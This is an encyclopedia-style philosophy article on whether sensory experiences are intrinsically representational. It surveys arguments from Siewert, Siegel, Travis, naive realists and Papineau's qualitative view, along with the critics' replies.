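# Whether Experiences Can Represent Anything Beyond Themselves

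## What it means for an experience to be about something

Intentionality is the property of being about, or directed at, something. A thought about San Francisco has it, as does a desire for chocolate. The word has little to do with doing things intentionally. Franz Brentano took the term from medieval writers in 1874, and philosophers have argued since then about what the property is and which states have it. Sensory experience is one of the contested cases. Someone who sees a ball seems to have an experience of a thing outside the mind, yet an experience that seems just the same could occur with no ball there. Some philosophers hold that experiences are nonetheless about external things by their very nature. Others hold that experiences come to be about such things only through their causes or functions, so that an experience, taken in itself, is about nothing.

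### The terms, on one example

David Papineau, the British philosopher who wrote *The Metaphysics of Sensory Experience* (2021), gives the example of looking at a yellow ball in the middle of his garden lawn. In *Papineau on Sensory Experience*, Byrne (2023) imagines that while he is looking at the ball, God vaporizes it but keeps Byrne's visual system in the same state. Byrne notices no change and reports that he is still attending to the ball's colour, but he is now hallucinating a ball rather than perceiving one. In a case of illusion, there is a ball, but it is white and odd lighting makes it look yellow.

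An experience is a conscious sensory episode, whether a perception, an illusion or a hallucination. Philosophers speak of an experience "as of" a yellow ball when they want to leave open which of these it is. They use this phrase because seeing a yellow ball requires a ball to be there, while a person can seem to see one in an empty garden.

The phenomenal character of an experience is what it is like for the subject to have it. Here, it is the way things look to someone who seems to see something round and yellow against green. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness and Intentionality* (2002) contrasts the feeling of falling off a branch, which has phenomenal character, with the fall itself, which has none. People in dreamless sleep also sense and adjust the position of their limbs, presumably without this feeling any way to them. Some philosophers have doubts about the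 notion. Christopher Hill thinks that being struck by a thought is not an experience in the sense that feeling a foot tingle is, and Byrne has questioned whether philosophers have a clear special sense of "experience" at all.

Content is what a state represents, or how it represents things as being. The content of the ball experience is roughly that something yellow and round lies ahead on the grass. Its accuracy conditions are how the world must be for the experience to be correct. While the ball is there, the garden meets these conditions. After God has intervened, it does not, although the perceiver cannot tell this by looking. In the case of the white ball under odd lighting, the conditions are only partly met, since something round is there but nothing yellow. The accuracy conditions of beliefs are usually called truth conditions. John Searle extended the idea to "conditions of satisfaction",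 which intentions also have. An intention is satisfied when the person carries it out.

Reference is the relation between a state and the particular thing or property it picks out. It can change while content stays the same. Suppose that while the perceiver blinks, a neighbour swaps the ball for another that looks just like it. The perceiver still sees something yellow and round on the grass, but is now looking at a different ball. Content can also vary while reference stays the same. Edmund Husserl, Brentano's student and the central figure of the phenomenological movement, pointed out that one can think of the Kaiser as the grandson of Queen Victoria or as the son of Friedrich III. Both thoughts are about the same man but present him differently.

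The vehicle is the state that does the representing, as distinct from what it represents. Papineau (2023), in *Précis of The Metaphysics of Sensory Experience*, compares experiences with the written sentence "Elvis once visited Paris". The vehicle is the marks on the page, which have a shape and a length. The content is that Elvis once visited Paris, and the same marks could have meant something else, or nothing. In the case of the ball, the vehicle is presumably a state of the perceiver's brain, which need not be yellow or round. Much of the dispute about experience is over whether the same experience could likewise have had a different content, or none.

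The sentence about Elvis also gets its content from people who speak English and have thoughts about Elvis. Content is derived when a state or sign has it because of other states that already have content, and original when a state has it by itself. *Consciousness and Intentionality* (Mendelovici and Bourget 2022) gives linguistic meaning as the stock example of derived content. Theories of intentionality compete mainly over original content, because a theory that explained only derived content would always leave some content unexplained.

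### Two things called representation

Mendelovici (2023), in *Truth and Content in Sensory Experience*, distinguishes two things people mean by "represent." In the first sense, a person represents something when she has it before her mind, as what she is thinking, imagining or perceptually experiencing. The picture in a cartoon character's thought bubble shows content in this sense. In the second sense, a state represents something when the world has to meet some condition for the state to be true or accurate. This definition does not mention how things seem to anyone.

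The idea of something's being before the mind goes back to a passage Brentano published in 1874. "Every mental phenomenon includes something as object within itself", he wrote, and he gave examples: in judgment something is affirmed or denied, in love something is loved, in desire something is desired. He called this the "intentional inexistence" of an object, meaning its existence *in* the mental act. Brentano complained that his students misunderstood him, he later revised his position, and scholars still disagree over what he took such an object to be. Mendelovici takes a modest point from the passage, that the object of a mental state need not be a thing in the world, an abstract proposition or a truth condition. Her distinction does not depend on this being what Brentano meant.

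Papineau's 2021 book gives a clear example of the other usage. He writes that any representational state "lays down a condition for the world to satisfy", and he pictures this as a line through the space of possibilities, with those that make the state true on one side and the rest on the other. On this definition, if the ball experience represents, a garden with a yellow ball in the right place falls on one side and an empty garden on the other.

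Mendelovici agrees that people commonly assume that whatever a person has before the mind sets a condition the world must meet to match it, but calls this a substantive claim that needs an argument. If it appears to someone that there is a yellow ball on the lawn, either there is one or there isn't, so the appearance seems to bring such a condition with it. But what a person has before the mind might leave unsettled how the world would have to be to match. It is easier to see that a mental state can have a truth condition when nothing is before the mind. Most philosophers credit a person in dreamless sleep with the belief that grass is green, and that belief is true or false even though the sleeper has nothing before the mind.

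Both definitions have drawbacks. Papineau's is precise, but a philosopher who thinks that presentation is the real phenomenon will say that it defines something else. Mendelovici and Bourget define intentionality as whatever we notice in our own thoughts and visual experiences and feel tempted to describe with words such as "about" and "of". They define it this way to avoid building a theory into the definition, but someone who looks inward and finds nothing that fits this description has little to go on. Even the co-authors do not quite agree, since Bourget has elsewhere preferred to define intentionality as a relation to propositions.

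The distinction affects how one reads the debate. Papineau and Mendelovici both think that experiences are intrinsic states of people, which correlate with their surroundings but could have existed without those surroundings. Papineau concludes that experiences are not essentially representational, and Mendelovici concludes that they are. They disagree partly about what "representational" means and partly about where the truth conditions of an experience come from.

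### Four tests for an account

A theory of content must explain both why a state has any content at all and why it has that content rather than some other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) separates these two tasks.

A theory of representation has to allow for error, and the simplest causal theory does not. On that theory, a state represents that an F is present if and only if the presence of an F is always what causes states of that type. Jerry Fodor showed the problem in 1987. Cats usually cause Joan's belief that there is a cat, but one day a small fox causes it. Intuitively, Joan has made a mistake. But because foxes are now among the causes of the belief, the theory implies that its content was "a cat or a small fox is present" all along, which is true. Any apparent mistake widens the content in this way, so it no longer counts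 as a mistake. Likewise, if a lemon on the lawn ever causes the ball experience, the theory implies that the experience was never simply as of a ball. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the unwanted "or".

A theory also has to cover things that do not exist, since people think about Zeus and Shangri-La and hallucinate snakes. This makes it hard to treat aboutness as an ordinary relation, because an ordinary relation, such as kicking a ball, requires both things to exist. Husserl thought it a fundamental error to put a special object in the mind for the hallucination to be about. In his view, the object of a hallucination does not exist, and the experience is still "of" a snake because of the interpretation it involves, which he called its matter. Disjunctivist philosophers of perception, however, can reject the demand for one account of both seeing and hallucinating. They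 say that seeing a snake is a relation to that very snake and could not occur without it, while a hallucination is a different kind of state, even when its subject cannot tell it from seeing. They then need a separate account of hallucination.

An account of representation must also explain why an experience has one content rather than many. A frog shoots out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. Where frogs live, these are often flies, which are food. So does the state in the frog's visual system represent a fly, food, or something small, dark and moving? The three usually occur together, and it is not obvious which facts about the frog could favour one of them. The answer determines what counts as a mistake. A frog that snaps at a moving pellet is wrong if the content is food, but right if the content is only something small, dark and moving. Vague content is harder to accept for the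 person on the lawn looking at the ball than for the frog, because the person seems to see something yellow and round, not merely something that tends to go with yellow balls.

The last requirement concerns distance. The ball causes the experience through the light it reflects, the pattern of stimulation on the retina and the signals in the optic nerve. These later links in the causal chain are closer to the experience than the ball is, yet the person seems to see a ball. Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, treats it as a basic fact that perception represents external objects and their properties, not light waves or retinal images. Behaviour supports this view, since people walk across a room to sit on a chair, which they would hardly do if vision represented only a stream of light. Perceptual constancy also supports it, since the ball keeps looking the same colour when passing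 clouds change the light it reflects. Husserl and, much later, Tyler Burge both made constancy central to explaining how perception comes to be about objects. Husserl started from changes in appearances while the object seems constant, and Burge from changes in the stimulation of the retina.

An example from Fred Dretske (1986) shows that distance and error are connected. Certain ocean bacteria cannot live with much oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that point them towards magnetic north, which leads them down into sediment with little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria swim up and die. This is an error if the magnets represent where the low-oxygen sediment is. If they represent only the direction of the local magnetic field, they are correct even though the bacteria die. On a theory that lets content stop at the near end of the chain, very few representations will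 count as mistakes, and the white ball under odd lighting would count as correctly seen. It is reasonable to doubt that bacteria represent anything, but the same difficulty arises for the human eye.

### Three imaginary cases and five views

Philosophers also test theories on imaginary subjects who are internally as they would be in ordinary life, but something outside them is different.

The brain in a vat has no body, and a computer supplies the signals that eyes and ears would otherwise send. The brain has an experience as of a yellow ball on a lawn, just like that of a person in a garden. States of the computer reliably cause this experience.

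The swamp person comes into existence suddenly and by chance, with all the internal states of a person with an ordinary history. It has never learned anything or encountered a ball, and it has no ancestors. It opens its eyes in front of a yellow ball.

In 1975, Hilary Putnam described Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and taps looks and behaves like water but is a different chemical substance. A woman on Earth and her exact counterpart on Twin Earth know no chemistry. Each looks at a glass and has a thought she would express with the word "water".

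Five views give different answers about such subjects and about the person on the lawn. Tracking theories derive content from causal, informational or functional links between inner states and the environment. The branch that appeals to functions fixed by selection or learning is called teleosemantics. Representationalism holds that an experience's phenomenal character consists in representing something, perhaps in a certain way, and many representationalists add a tracking theory to explain the representing. The theory of phenomenal intentionality holds that some states are about things because of their phenomenal character alone, and that all other intentionality derives at least partly from theirs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) sets out stronger and weaker versions. Papineau's qualitative view is that experiences are intrinsic states that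 represent only through contingent links to the environment, much as the marks about Elvis do. Naive realism holds that perceiving is a relation to external things and that this relation partly makes up the experience, so Byrne has a different experience once the ball is gone, even though he is still gazing at the spot where it was.

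## Arguments that experience has accuracy conditions by its nature

Chalmers (2004), in *The Representational Character of Experience*, calls the view that visual experiences always have representational content "extremely plausible, and rarely denied". Several philosophers go further and hold that an experience has accuracy conditions because of its phenomenal character, so that nobody could have an experience as of a yellow ball without thereby being right or wrong about what is there. Papineau denies this because he thinks the same conscious state could have represented nothing.

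### Siewert's argument from looks to accuracy

Charles Siewert argued for the stronger claim at length in *The Significance of Consciousness* (1998). His example is an experience in which it looks as if something X-shaped is in a certain position, but the ball on the lawn serves as well. Let E be the experience of its seeming to someone just as it does when it looks as if something round lies ahead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs the argument in five steps, which come to this for the ball:

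1. Necessarily, if someone has E, then in virtue of having E it looks to her as if something round lies ahead.
2. Necessarily, if it looks to her as if something round lies ahead, she is accurate if something round does lie there and inaccurate if not.
3. So, in virtue of having E, she is assessable for accuracy.
4. If someone is assessable for accuracy in virtue of being in a state, that state has intentional content.
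5. So E necessarily has intentional content.

None of these steps relies on causes, evolution or learning, so if the argument works, it also works for the brain in a vat and the swamp person.

The words "in virtue of" are important here. Perhaps everyone who has E is assessable for accuracy only because people always add an interpretation to it. Similarly, if everyone who saw the marks "Elvis once visited Paris" could not help reading them as English, the marks would always have a truth condition, but only because of how readers interpreted them. Siewert recognized this problem and spent more than twenty pages trying to rule out the possible sources of such an interpretation.

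Gertler (2001), in *The relationship between phenomenality and intentionality*, raised a different objection. She grants that having certain phenomenal features logically suffices for having certain intentional ones. Siewert concludes that phenomenal features are inherently intentional, but Gertler replies that the sufficiency might hold because intentional features are inherently phenomenal. Similarly, the fact that every triangle has three sides and three angles does not alone settle whether the sides explain the angles or the reverse. On Gertler's alternative, the experience of the person on the lawn has its phenomenal character because she represents something round ahead.

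For the alternative to fit the facts, though, only that content can produce the character. Otherwise someone could have the character without the content, which Gertler has granted is impossible. The content also isn't enough by itself, since, as Chalmers points out, people seem able to represent most contents unconsciously, in belief or in subliminal perception, with no phenomenal character. So a defender of the alternative has to say, as many representationalists do, that character comes from representing something in a particular manner.

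In *Phenomenality and intentionality* (2004), Siewert replied that Gertler had misread him. He meant that the phenomenal is itself intentional, and that its being intentional does not explain it. He did not mean that the phenomenal explains the intentional. His case against theories that explain consciousness through representation relies on other chapters of the book. The reply meets the objection by weakening the conclusion. A representationalist who explains phenomenal character by content can accept all five steps, and so can someone who explains content by phenomenal character. Adam Pautz, in *The Interdependence of Phenomenology and Intentionality*, combines parts of the two positions. He holds that experiences help to ground the intentionality of perceptual beliefs, and can do so because they are themselves intentional states of a more basic kind.

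### What introspection finds

Siewert's opening step relies on how things seem when one has an experience. Gilbert Harman gave the best-known description of this in 1990, in a passage that Byrne (2007) presented to his students in *Topics in the Philosophy of Mind*. In Harman's example, Eloise looks at a tree and experiences its colours as features of the tree and its surroundings, not of her experience. If she tries to turn her attention from the tree to her experience of it, she finds only more features of the tree. Philosophers call experience transparent in this respect because one seems to look through it to the things seen.

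Horgan and Tienson (2002) use similar observations against what they call separatism, the view that the phenomenal and intentional aspects of the mind are independent of each other. Their example is seeing a red pen on a nearby table, with a red-armed chair a bit behind it. There is something it is like to see the red, but one sees the red as a property of the pen. One sees the pen as located relative to oneself, in a room with a floor, walls and windows. Horgan and Tienson think that this spatial character is part of the phenomenology. Even if one considers only what it is like to see that shade, the red still seems to belong to a thing out there. They conclude that sensory states have content that is "inseparable from their phenomenal character".

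They extend the claim to touch and pain. Someone who picks up an apple feels its smoothness and firmness as properties of the apple, and someone in pain feels the pain as located in a part of the body, even if that part has been amputated. They also admit that touch involves sensations that people seldom attend to and that seem to be the sort of thing only a sentient being could have. So touch is not completely transparent, and vision may not be either, since some philosophers think that a blurred experience presents itself as blurred.

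Horgan and Tienson move from the red pen to accuracy conditions by imagining phenomenal duplicates, two creatures whose experiences are exactly alike throughout their existence. One might be a person and the other a brain in a vat. Both have the experience of seeing a picture hanging crooked. Whether each experience is accurate depends on the creature's surroundings, but in both cases there must be a picture in front of the creature and it must be crooked. Both might then have the experience of checking with a level, or of discovering that the "picture" is a hologram. Horgan and Tienson allow that the truth conditions differ in another sense. If two duplicates are looking at two pictures, the accuracy of each perception depends on the particular picture its subject sees, and phenomenal character does not determine which picture that is.

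Introspection gives some support to all this. It counts against the idea that seeing the pen consists of a red sensation in the mind plus a separate thought that the sensation has an outside cause. But Howell (2013), who accepts that experience is transparent "at least in some sense", asks whether anything of philosophical interest follows, and there are reasons to hesitate. The red could seem to be on the pen even if nothing on the pen is as the red seems. Some theories hold that perceptual content is systematically mistaken in this way, and Howell defends them against some of the usual objections. Introspection also reaches only the experiences that people actually have, so it cannot establish Horgan and Tienson's claim that *no* possible creature could have this phenomenal character without this content.

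Eloise finds the tree and its colours before her, so her experience represents them in one of Mendelovici's two senses. A further argument is needed to show that the experience also sets a condition that the world may fail to meet. A naive realist would say that Eloise finds the tree's features when she attends to her experience because the tree is part of it.

### Siegel's argument from properties

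Siegel tries to supply that further step in *The Contents of Visual Experience* (2010). She first rejects a simpler argument. According to this argument, people readily sort experiences into accurate and inaccurate ones, so experiences must have accuracy conditions, and these conditions are their contents. But some accuracy conditions are too trivial to be contents. Every accurate experience meets the condition of being an accurate experience, much as every blue thing meets the condition of being blue, but nobody would call that condition the content of seeing a sandwich. Siegel therefore requires that an experience convey its content to the subject.

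Siegel's own argument starts with what visual experience is like. When someone sees a cube, it looks to have edges, a colour and a location. One cannot see it, or even seem to see it, as a bare object with no properties. So, Siegel says, every visual experience presents some cluster of properties as instantiated, that is, as belonging to something other than the experience itself. If an experience presents redness and cubical shape in this way, then things are as the experience presents them only if something is red and cubical. The world may or may not meet this condition, which is built from properties that the experience conveys to the subject. The experience's content is the sum of all such conditions.

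Siegel contrasts experience with hope. A person with her eyes shut can hope that there is a red cube in front of her. The content of her hope is true or false, but the hope itself is neither, because it does not present the cube as actually being there. A visual experience of the cube does, so Siegel thinks the experience itself can be accurate, as well as its content. Her argument is more informative than Siewert's because it derives the accuracy conditions from the properties that figure in the experience. But it relies heavily on the claim that the experience presents the cube *as* red, and one may reject that claim while agreeing that the cube's redness is in view.

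### The lemon and the soap

Charles Travis denies that experience has accuracy conditions. In perception, he writes, things "are just presented to us, full stop". In *The Silence of the Senses*, Travis (2004) accepts that experience may mislead, but holds that something can mislead without representing. A wet pavement can make someone think it has rained when a neighbour has been hosing down his car, though the pavement represents nothing.

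Wilson (2018), in *Are the Senses Silent?*, makes clear that Travis's target is a particular view of conscious experience. On this view, an experience has a "face value", one definite way it represents things as being, which the subject may accept or decline. She must also be able to recognise the face value from having the experience, without relying on her other beliefs. Travis argues that no experience can meet both demands. He does not deny that brain states carry information, or that tree rings represent a tree's age in a loose sense.

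Suppose that Arvo, the perceiver in Wilson's example, sees something that looks like a lemon, and that a manufacturer has made bars of soap that look just the same. Resemblance is symmetric, so a lemon also looks like the soap, and like a wax lemon or a hollow lemon façade. Suppose the thing Arvo sees is soap. His experience is inaccurate if it represents a lemon, but accurate if it represents lemon-shaped soap. If it represents only something with a yellow, lemon-shaped surface, it is accurate whether he is facing fruit or soap. The look is the same whichever of these his experience represents, so Arvo cannot use it to tell which content his experience has.

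Another sense of "looks" does select one possibility. Arvo may say that it looks as if there is a lemon there, meaning that this is what he gathers from what he sees. In a chemist's shop, with an exactly similar experience, he may gather that there is soap. He gets the same visual information in both places, and the difference comes from what he expects to find in a chemist's. So this sort of look belongs to judgement. Travis concludes that no wholly visual look fits only one state of affairs.

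Someone might reply that the experience represents the object as a lemon or soap or wax and so on, or that it represents only that something has a lemonish appearance. In either case, Arvo's experience is accurate when he is looking at the soap. Wilson adds that an experience that represents only appearances gives its subject very little information about the world, and in the worst case could never be wrong.

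The dilemma also causes trouble for Siewert's argument, which infers that someone is accurate or inaccurate from the fact that it looks to her as if something round lies ahead. If "looks" means visual resemblance, there are many possible accuracy conditions, and the argument has not shown which one applies. If it means what she gathers, the condition may come from her judgement rather than her experience. If it means that her experience represents something round, the argument assumes what it was meant to prove. The blog post *On McDowell's response to Travis' 'The silence of the senses'* (2017) quotes a passage in which Travis calls a similar move "cheating". He objects that looks defined in this way could not be what lets a subject recognise the content.

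### Seeing without representing

Naive realists can replace content with the perceiver's relation to the ball. John Campbell connects this relation with attention and takes it to include the standpoint from which she sees the ball. Naive realists who reject content altogether hold that the experience presents the ball, that she can then judge that it is yellow, and that any mistake is in the judgement.

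Naive realists can describe an illusion without saying that the experience is wrong. Bill Brewer explains how things look by their visually relevant similarities to standard examples. A white ball under odd lighting has such similarities to ordinary yellow things, and the perceiver wrongly takes it to be yellow. Someone who knows about the lighting will judge that the ball is white, though it will still look yellow to them. A representationalist says that this person's experience is still inaccurate and that their knowledge corrects it, while a naive realist says that they make no error, since the ball really is similar to yellow balls in that light. Looking at the ball again seems unlikely to settle the disagreement.

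Hallucination is harder for the naive realist to explain, because there is no ball for the experience to present. Disjunctivists, including Travis, need a separate account of it, and some say only that the subject cannot tell it apart from seeing a ball. On this view, any mistake she makes is in judging that a ball is there. This would explain why the two cases seem alike without giving them a shared content. It also blocks the argument from phenomenal duplicates, since a naive realist need not grant that the brain in a vat has the same kind of experience as the person who sees the picture.

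Siegel's examples make this harder to accept. A person at home hallucinates being in an airport. Another hallucinates an airport while standing in one, and by coincidence the scene in front of her is exactly as her hallucination presents it. It seems that only the second hallucination matches its surroundings. Yet neither person sees what she seems to see, so contact with objects cannot explain the difference.

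Siegel suggests that a naive realist might say the subject of the matching hallucination cannot tell it apart from seeing something with a certain cluster of properties, and that something with those properties is in fact there. But this account compares the properties that figure in the hallucination with those in the room, and Siegel sees little difference between making that comparison and assessing accuracy. She adds that the account is hard to apply to a simple creature that has experiences but no knowledge, because philosophers usually define "cannot tell apart" in terms of what the subject can know.

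### How Siegel and Byrne answer Travis

Siegel thinks one can accept both naive realism and the view that experiences have content. On standard versions of naive realism, a perceiver is related to the ball's properties as well as to the ball, and she argues that once properties are in the experience, accuracy conditions follow. Only a radical version that left properties out would conflict with content, and she finds that version implausible. Experiences could still be accurate or inaccurate even if accuracy were less fundamental than successful perception. Travis can reply that a property may be in view without the experience presenting anything as having it. The airport cases challenge this reply, though he could try to explain the difference between them by the judgements each hallucinator would be inclined to make.

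Siegel replies to the problem of the lemon and the soap that looks play no part in fixing the content of an experience, so it does not matter that they fail to select one content. Wilson thinks this misses the point, because Travis is asking how a subject can recognise the content of her experience, not what gives it that content. Siegel cannot easily set this question aside, because she herself requires that experience convey its content.

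In *Experience and Content*, Byrne (2009) defends perceptual content but limits it, in vision, to roughly the output of "mid-level" processing. On a natural reading, this includes colour and shape but not the property of being a lemon. Arvo's perception of the soap would then accurately represent something yellow and oval at a certain place, and his mistake would be believing that it is a lemon. Byrne accepts that this partly vindicates his opponents, since he too thinks that perceptual error is due to false belief.

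Thin content removes the soap as a counterexample, but Travis can repeat the argument for colours and shapes. A white thing in blue light can look just like a blue thing in ordinary light, and a circle seen at an angle can look like an oval. Byrne therefore appeals to a way of looking blue or oval that involves no comparison with other things. He argues that Travis needs such looks too, because Travis explains looking like a lemon as looking the way lemons *look*, and the explanation would be circular if this last "look" were also comparative. Wilson answers with Brewer's account, which explains looking blue by similarity to standard blue things, without using "look". If that account is right, the white thing in blue light raises the same problem as the soap. Wilson calls the result a stand-off, which seems fair, because neither side has shown that looks must be comparative or that they cannot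 be.

The case that experiences are accurate or inaccurate is fairly strong, mainly because the two airport hallucinations are so hard to describe without saying so. *Phenomenology without Representation*, which argues against taking this for granted, concedes that its case is not decisive. The arguments for accuracy conditions give much weaker support to the claim that phenomenal character is what makes experiences accurate or inaccurate. Siewert's reply to Gertler leaves the order of explanation open, and Siegel's premise about properties assumes that experience presents things as having properties.

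A representationalist could also drop the demand that subjects be able to recognise the content of their experiences. Tyler Burge's work suggests that this demand over-intellectualises perception. Shahmoradi (2015) accepts that Travis may have shown that looks do not represent by themselves, but argues that perceptual experience must still represent because of how the visual system works. This defence of content creates a difficulty for Horgan and Tienson. If the workings of the visual system fix what an experience represents, two phenomenal duplicates with different visual systems could have experiences with different accuracy conditions, unless the same workings also fix what the experiences are like.

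## The view that experience in itself represents nothing

If something other than phenomenal character determines what an experience represents, the same experience might have represented something else, or nothing. Papineau accepts this for every sensory experience. He still thinks the experience as of a yellow ball represents a yellow ball, because yellow balls usually cause it and it leads people to act in ways that suit yellow balls. He uses a form of teleosemantics to explain how such links produce content.

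### Nothing but paint

Ned Block and Christopher Peacocke had already argued that colour and shape experiences have some qualities besides what they represent. Block calls these qualities "mental paint", since a painting has pigment as well as a scene it depicts. Papineau goes further and holds that experience is "all paint", meaning that it represents nothing in itself.

Someone who sees a yellow ball has a property that Papineau writes as yellow*. Yellow* is a property of the person, while yellow is a property of the ball. Yellow* represents yellow because the two usually occur together, but either could occur without the other. When odd lighting makes a white ball look yellow, someone who sees it has yellow* although nothing near her is yellow. If physicalism is true, yellow* is presumably a pattern of activity in the brain. But Papineau (2023) says in *Responses to Mendelovici, Pautz,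 and Byrne* that his view does not depend on physicalism and would also hold if experience consisted of some special mental stuff.

In a passage that Byrne quotes, Papineau imagines a perfect duplicate of his brain, with a vat to sustain it, that forms by chance in interstellar space and works just like his own for a few minutes. He thinks the duplicate would share all his experiences. But nothing would link its states systematically to the world, so they would represent no more than the sentence about Elvis would if the wind traced it on a mountain on Mars. Byrne took this to mean that the brain would have no inclination to believe that a ball was there. Papineau replies that experiences may well be essentially linked to the states that serve as beliefs, and that the brain in space would have those states too, but they would also lack content.

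Papineau thinks experience has structure. Colours and shapes in visual experience form stable clusters, which he calls quasi-objects and compares to patches moving around a television screen. He follows the philosopher Katalin Farkas, who pointed out that some elements of experience, such as after-images, move with the perceiver, while others do not. The quasi-object that represents the ball does not move with the perceiver, so it seems independent of her. Papineau understands why people conclude that it really is independent, but Farkas's observations concern only how elements of experience relate to each other, and the brain in space would have all the same elements.

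People also confuse quasi-objects with what philosophers call intentional objects, the things mental states are about, which may not exist. Brian Loar described a person who has a lemon experience, does not know whether it is a hallucination, and wants to say "that object may or may not exist". Papineau thinks this confuses two different things, since the quasi-lemon is part of the experience and exists whenever the experience does, whereas the lemon the experience represents may not exist. Someone who equates them will suppose that the yellow of real lemons is present in her experience even when she hallucinates. Papineau uses this confusion to explain why Eloise, in Harman's example, finds only the tree's features when she tries to attend to her experience. Her experience contains only paint, so she has nothing else to attend to, and she mistakes the paint for features of the tree.

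Byrne doubts that the coherence of experience could produce such an illusion. A series of Morse code messages might be coherent enough to convince someone that they were about the world, but that person would not conclude that dots and dashes are about the world by nature. Papineau answers that coherence was only the first part of his explanation and that the confusion over intentional objects explains the rest of the illusion. That confusion seems a lot to attribute to people who have never heard of intentional objects, though perhaps one can make the mistake without having the concept.

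The qualitative view descends from adverbialism, which C. J. Ducasse and Roderick Chisholm defended in the 1940s and 1950s. "Frank is experiencing a red object" appears to report a relation between Frank and an object, but Frank may be hallucinating. Crane and Grzankowski explain in *The Significance of the Many Property Problem* that adverbialists took the sentence to mean that Frank is experiencing *redly*. The adverb describes how he is experiencing, much as "gracefully" describes how someone dances. Papineau keeps the idea that an experience is a way a person is, but does not try to translate ordinary reports of experience into adverbs.

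### The case against naive realism

Papineau supports his view mostly by objecting to the others. French (2022), in a review of *The Metaphysics of Sensory Experience*, calls this a "last view standing argument". For example, naive realists say that seeing a ball and hallucinating one differ consciously, even when the subject could never detect the difference. Papineau thinks that the possibility of such differences would make it unclear what "conscious" meant.

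French compares the case to looking at a friend and not noticing that he has grown a moustache. One still sees the moustache, and it is what makes him look different. Similarly, a perceiver can introspect the ball's presence in her experience even if she cannot tell that a matching hallucination would lack it. This is a good reply because it does not require any part of either experience to be hidden from its subject.

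Naive realists have more trouble with the time light takes to travel. Moran (2021), in another review of *The Metaphysics of Sensory Experience*, gives the example of someone who sees a star that died millions of years ago. The experience is happening now, yet naive realists hold that the star is part of it. They can say that past things are as real as present ones, but they still have to explain how something in the distant past can be part of a present experience. For Papineau, the star is merely a distant cause of the experience.

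### The causal argument

Papineau's main opponents are representationalists, who usually say that a perceiver and a hallucinator can have exactly the same kind of experience. On their view, someone who hallucinates a yellow ball represents yellow although nothing around her is yellow. Many of them also say that yellow is present in her experience. Papineau finds this "little better than magic" and asks how a property so remote from her could get into her consciousness. He turns this into an argument:

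1. Instances of conscious sensory properties are concrete facts with causes and effects.
2. Instances of representational properties are abstract facts, which cannot be causes or effects.
3. So conscious sensory properties are not representational properties.

Papineau calls a fact concrete when a particular thing in space and time has a property or stands in a relation, such as a ball being yellow or being on a table. A conscious experience also seems to be concrete, since a nearby ball can cause it and it can cause someone to kick the ball. The facts of pure arithmetic are abstract and do not cause anything. Papineau classes representation with arithmetic because someone who represents yellow when nothing yellow is around is related to yellowness in general, which is not in any place. He argues that having accuracy conditions is abstract too, since it is a relation to a way the world might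 be but may not actually be.

French and Moran both reject the second premise. French argues that a fact can involve something abstract without being abstract itself. The person who represents yellow is a particular person at a particular time. Events in her surroundings and brain could produce her experience, and the experience could make her say something about yellow, without yellowness acting on anything. Moran points out that if she is related to yellowness, she has the property of being so related, and a particular person's having a property is a concrete fact by Papineau's own definition. Moran still thinks Papineau has found a real problem for representationalists but has not yet stated it rigorously.

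Byrne compares experience with causal explanations that mention numbers. For example, one can explain why someone heard three bangs by saying that the number of explosions was three, although three is an abstract object. Papineau replies that the cause is that there was an explosion, and another, and another, all different, and no more, and that the number is not part of it. He cites Hartry Field, who argued in *Science without Numbers* that physicists should always be able to replace explanations that relate things to numbers, such as their length in metres, with explanations that mention only the lengths themselves.

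A representationalist could adopt this reply and say that "she represents yellow" also describes a concrete fact by mentioning something abstract. Papineau would presumably say that the concrete fact is just that she has yellow*, which is not a representational property. Still, Byrne's example shows that one cannot tell whether a fact has effects merely by noticing that people usually describe it by mentioning something abstract.

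Pautz (2023) replies in *An Argument against Papineau's Qualitative View of Sensory Experience* that he is open to nominalism, the view that there are no abstract entities. A nominalist can say that a person represents that something is round without being related to an entity called roundness.

Pautz also argues that a relation to something abstract could have effects. In the 1990s, many philosophers worried that only basic physical properties really cause anything. The standard answer was that a higher-level property can count as a cause if it depends on physical properties in the right way and passes some further test, for example, that the effect would not have happened without it. Pautz thinks a certain brain state guarantees that a person represents something orange, round and moving to the right. Her representing this is distinct from the brain state but holds because of it, so it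 might pass the test for being a cause of her behaviour.

Papineau says he cannot see what representing would be if it did not involve a truth condition, a property or something similar. He accepts higher-level causes in general but thinks these tests produce nonsense when philosophers apply them to the wrong kinds of properties. He counts relations to abstract things among the wrong kinds. He infers this from the causes scientists have found elsewhere, none of which involves such a relation, rather than claiming to know it by pure reflection.

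This makes the second premise a generalization from other cases, and Pautz can say that experience is an exception. Mendelovici (2022), in *Attenuated Representationalism*, notes another gap. The conclusion is only that conscious and representational properties are not identical, so a representationalist could accept it and say that the conscious properties depend on the representational ones. But Mendelovici shares the worry behind the argument, because she finds it mysterious how a relation to something abstract could affect what an experience is like here and now. That worry is more convincing than the argument Papineau bases on it.

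### Whether "round" belongs in the definition

Pautz gives his own argument against the qualitative view. He imagines seeing an orange move slowly to the right and asks what it is to have this experience. He thinks the full answer must include spatial terms such as "round" and "moving to the right", and he calls this the spatial claim. He compares it to saying what it is to be the Japanese flag, which requires mentioning the round red area in the middle.

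The other main theories satisfy the spatial claim. Sense-datum theorists say the subject is aware of a mental item that really is round. Naive realists say she sees a round thing, or is in a state she cannot tell apart from seeing one. Representationalists say she represents a round thing. But if having the experience is just being in a certain brain state, one can define it by which types of neurons fire, when, in which direction and how strongly. The word "round" does not appear in this definition. Papineau could call some feature of the brain state "quasi-roundness", but that feature would be nothing like the roundness of an orange. Pautz concludes that Papineau is committed to a "radical error theory" on which the experience lacks the character it seems to have.

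Papineau admits that he is denying something most people find obvious, but argues that common sense is less clear here than it looks. Suppose someone sees an orange to the left of a white box. Most people would say that the orange part of her experience is to the left of the box part. But if the box is also further away than the orange, it is much less obvious that the box part of her experience is further from her than the orange part.

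He also discusses the moon illusion, in which the moon looks much bigger near the horizon than overhead. A coin that exactly covers the overhead moon at arm's length also exactly covers the moon at the horizon, and the coin looks the same size both times. If the part of the experience corresponding to the coin has not grown, and it just covers the part corresponding to the moon in both cases, then the moon part has not grown either, even though the moon looks bigger.

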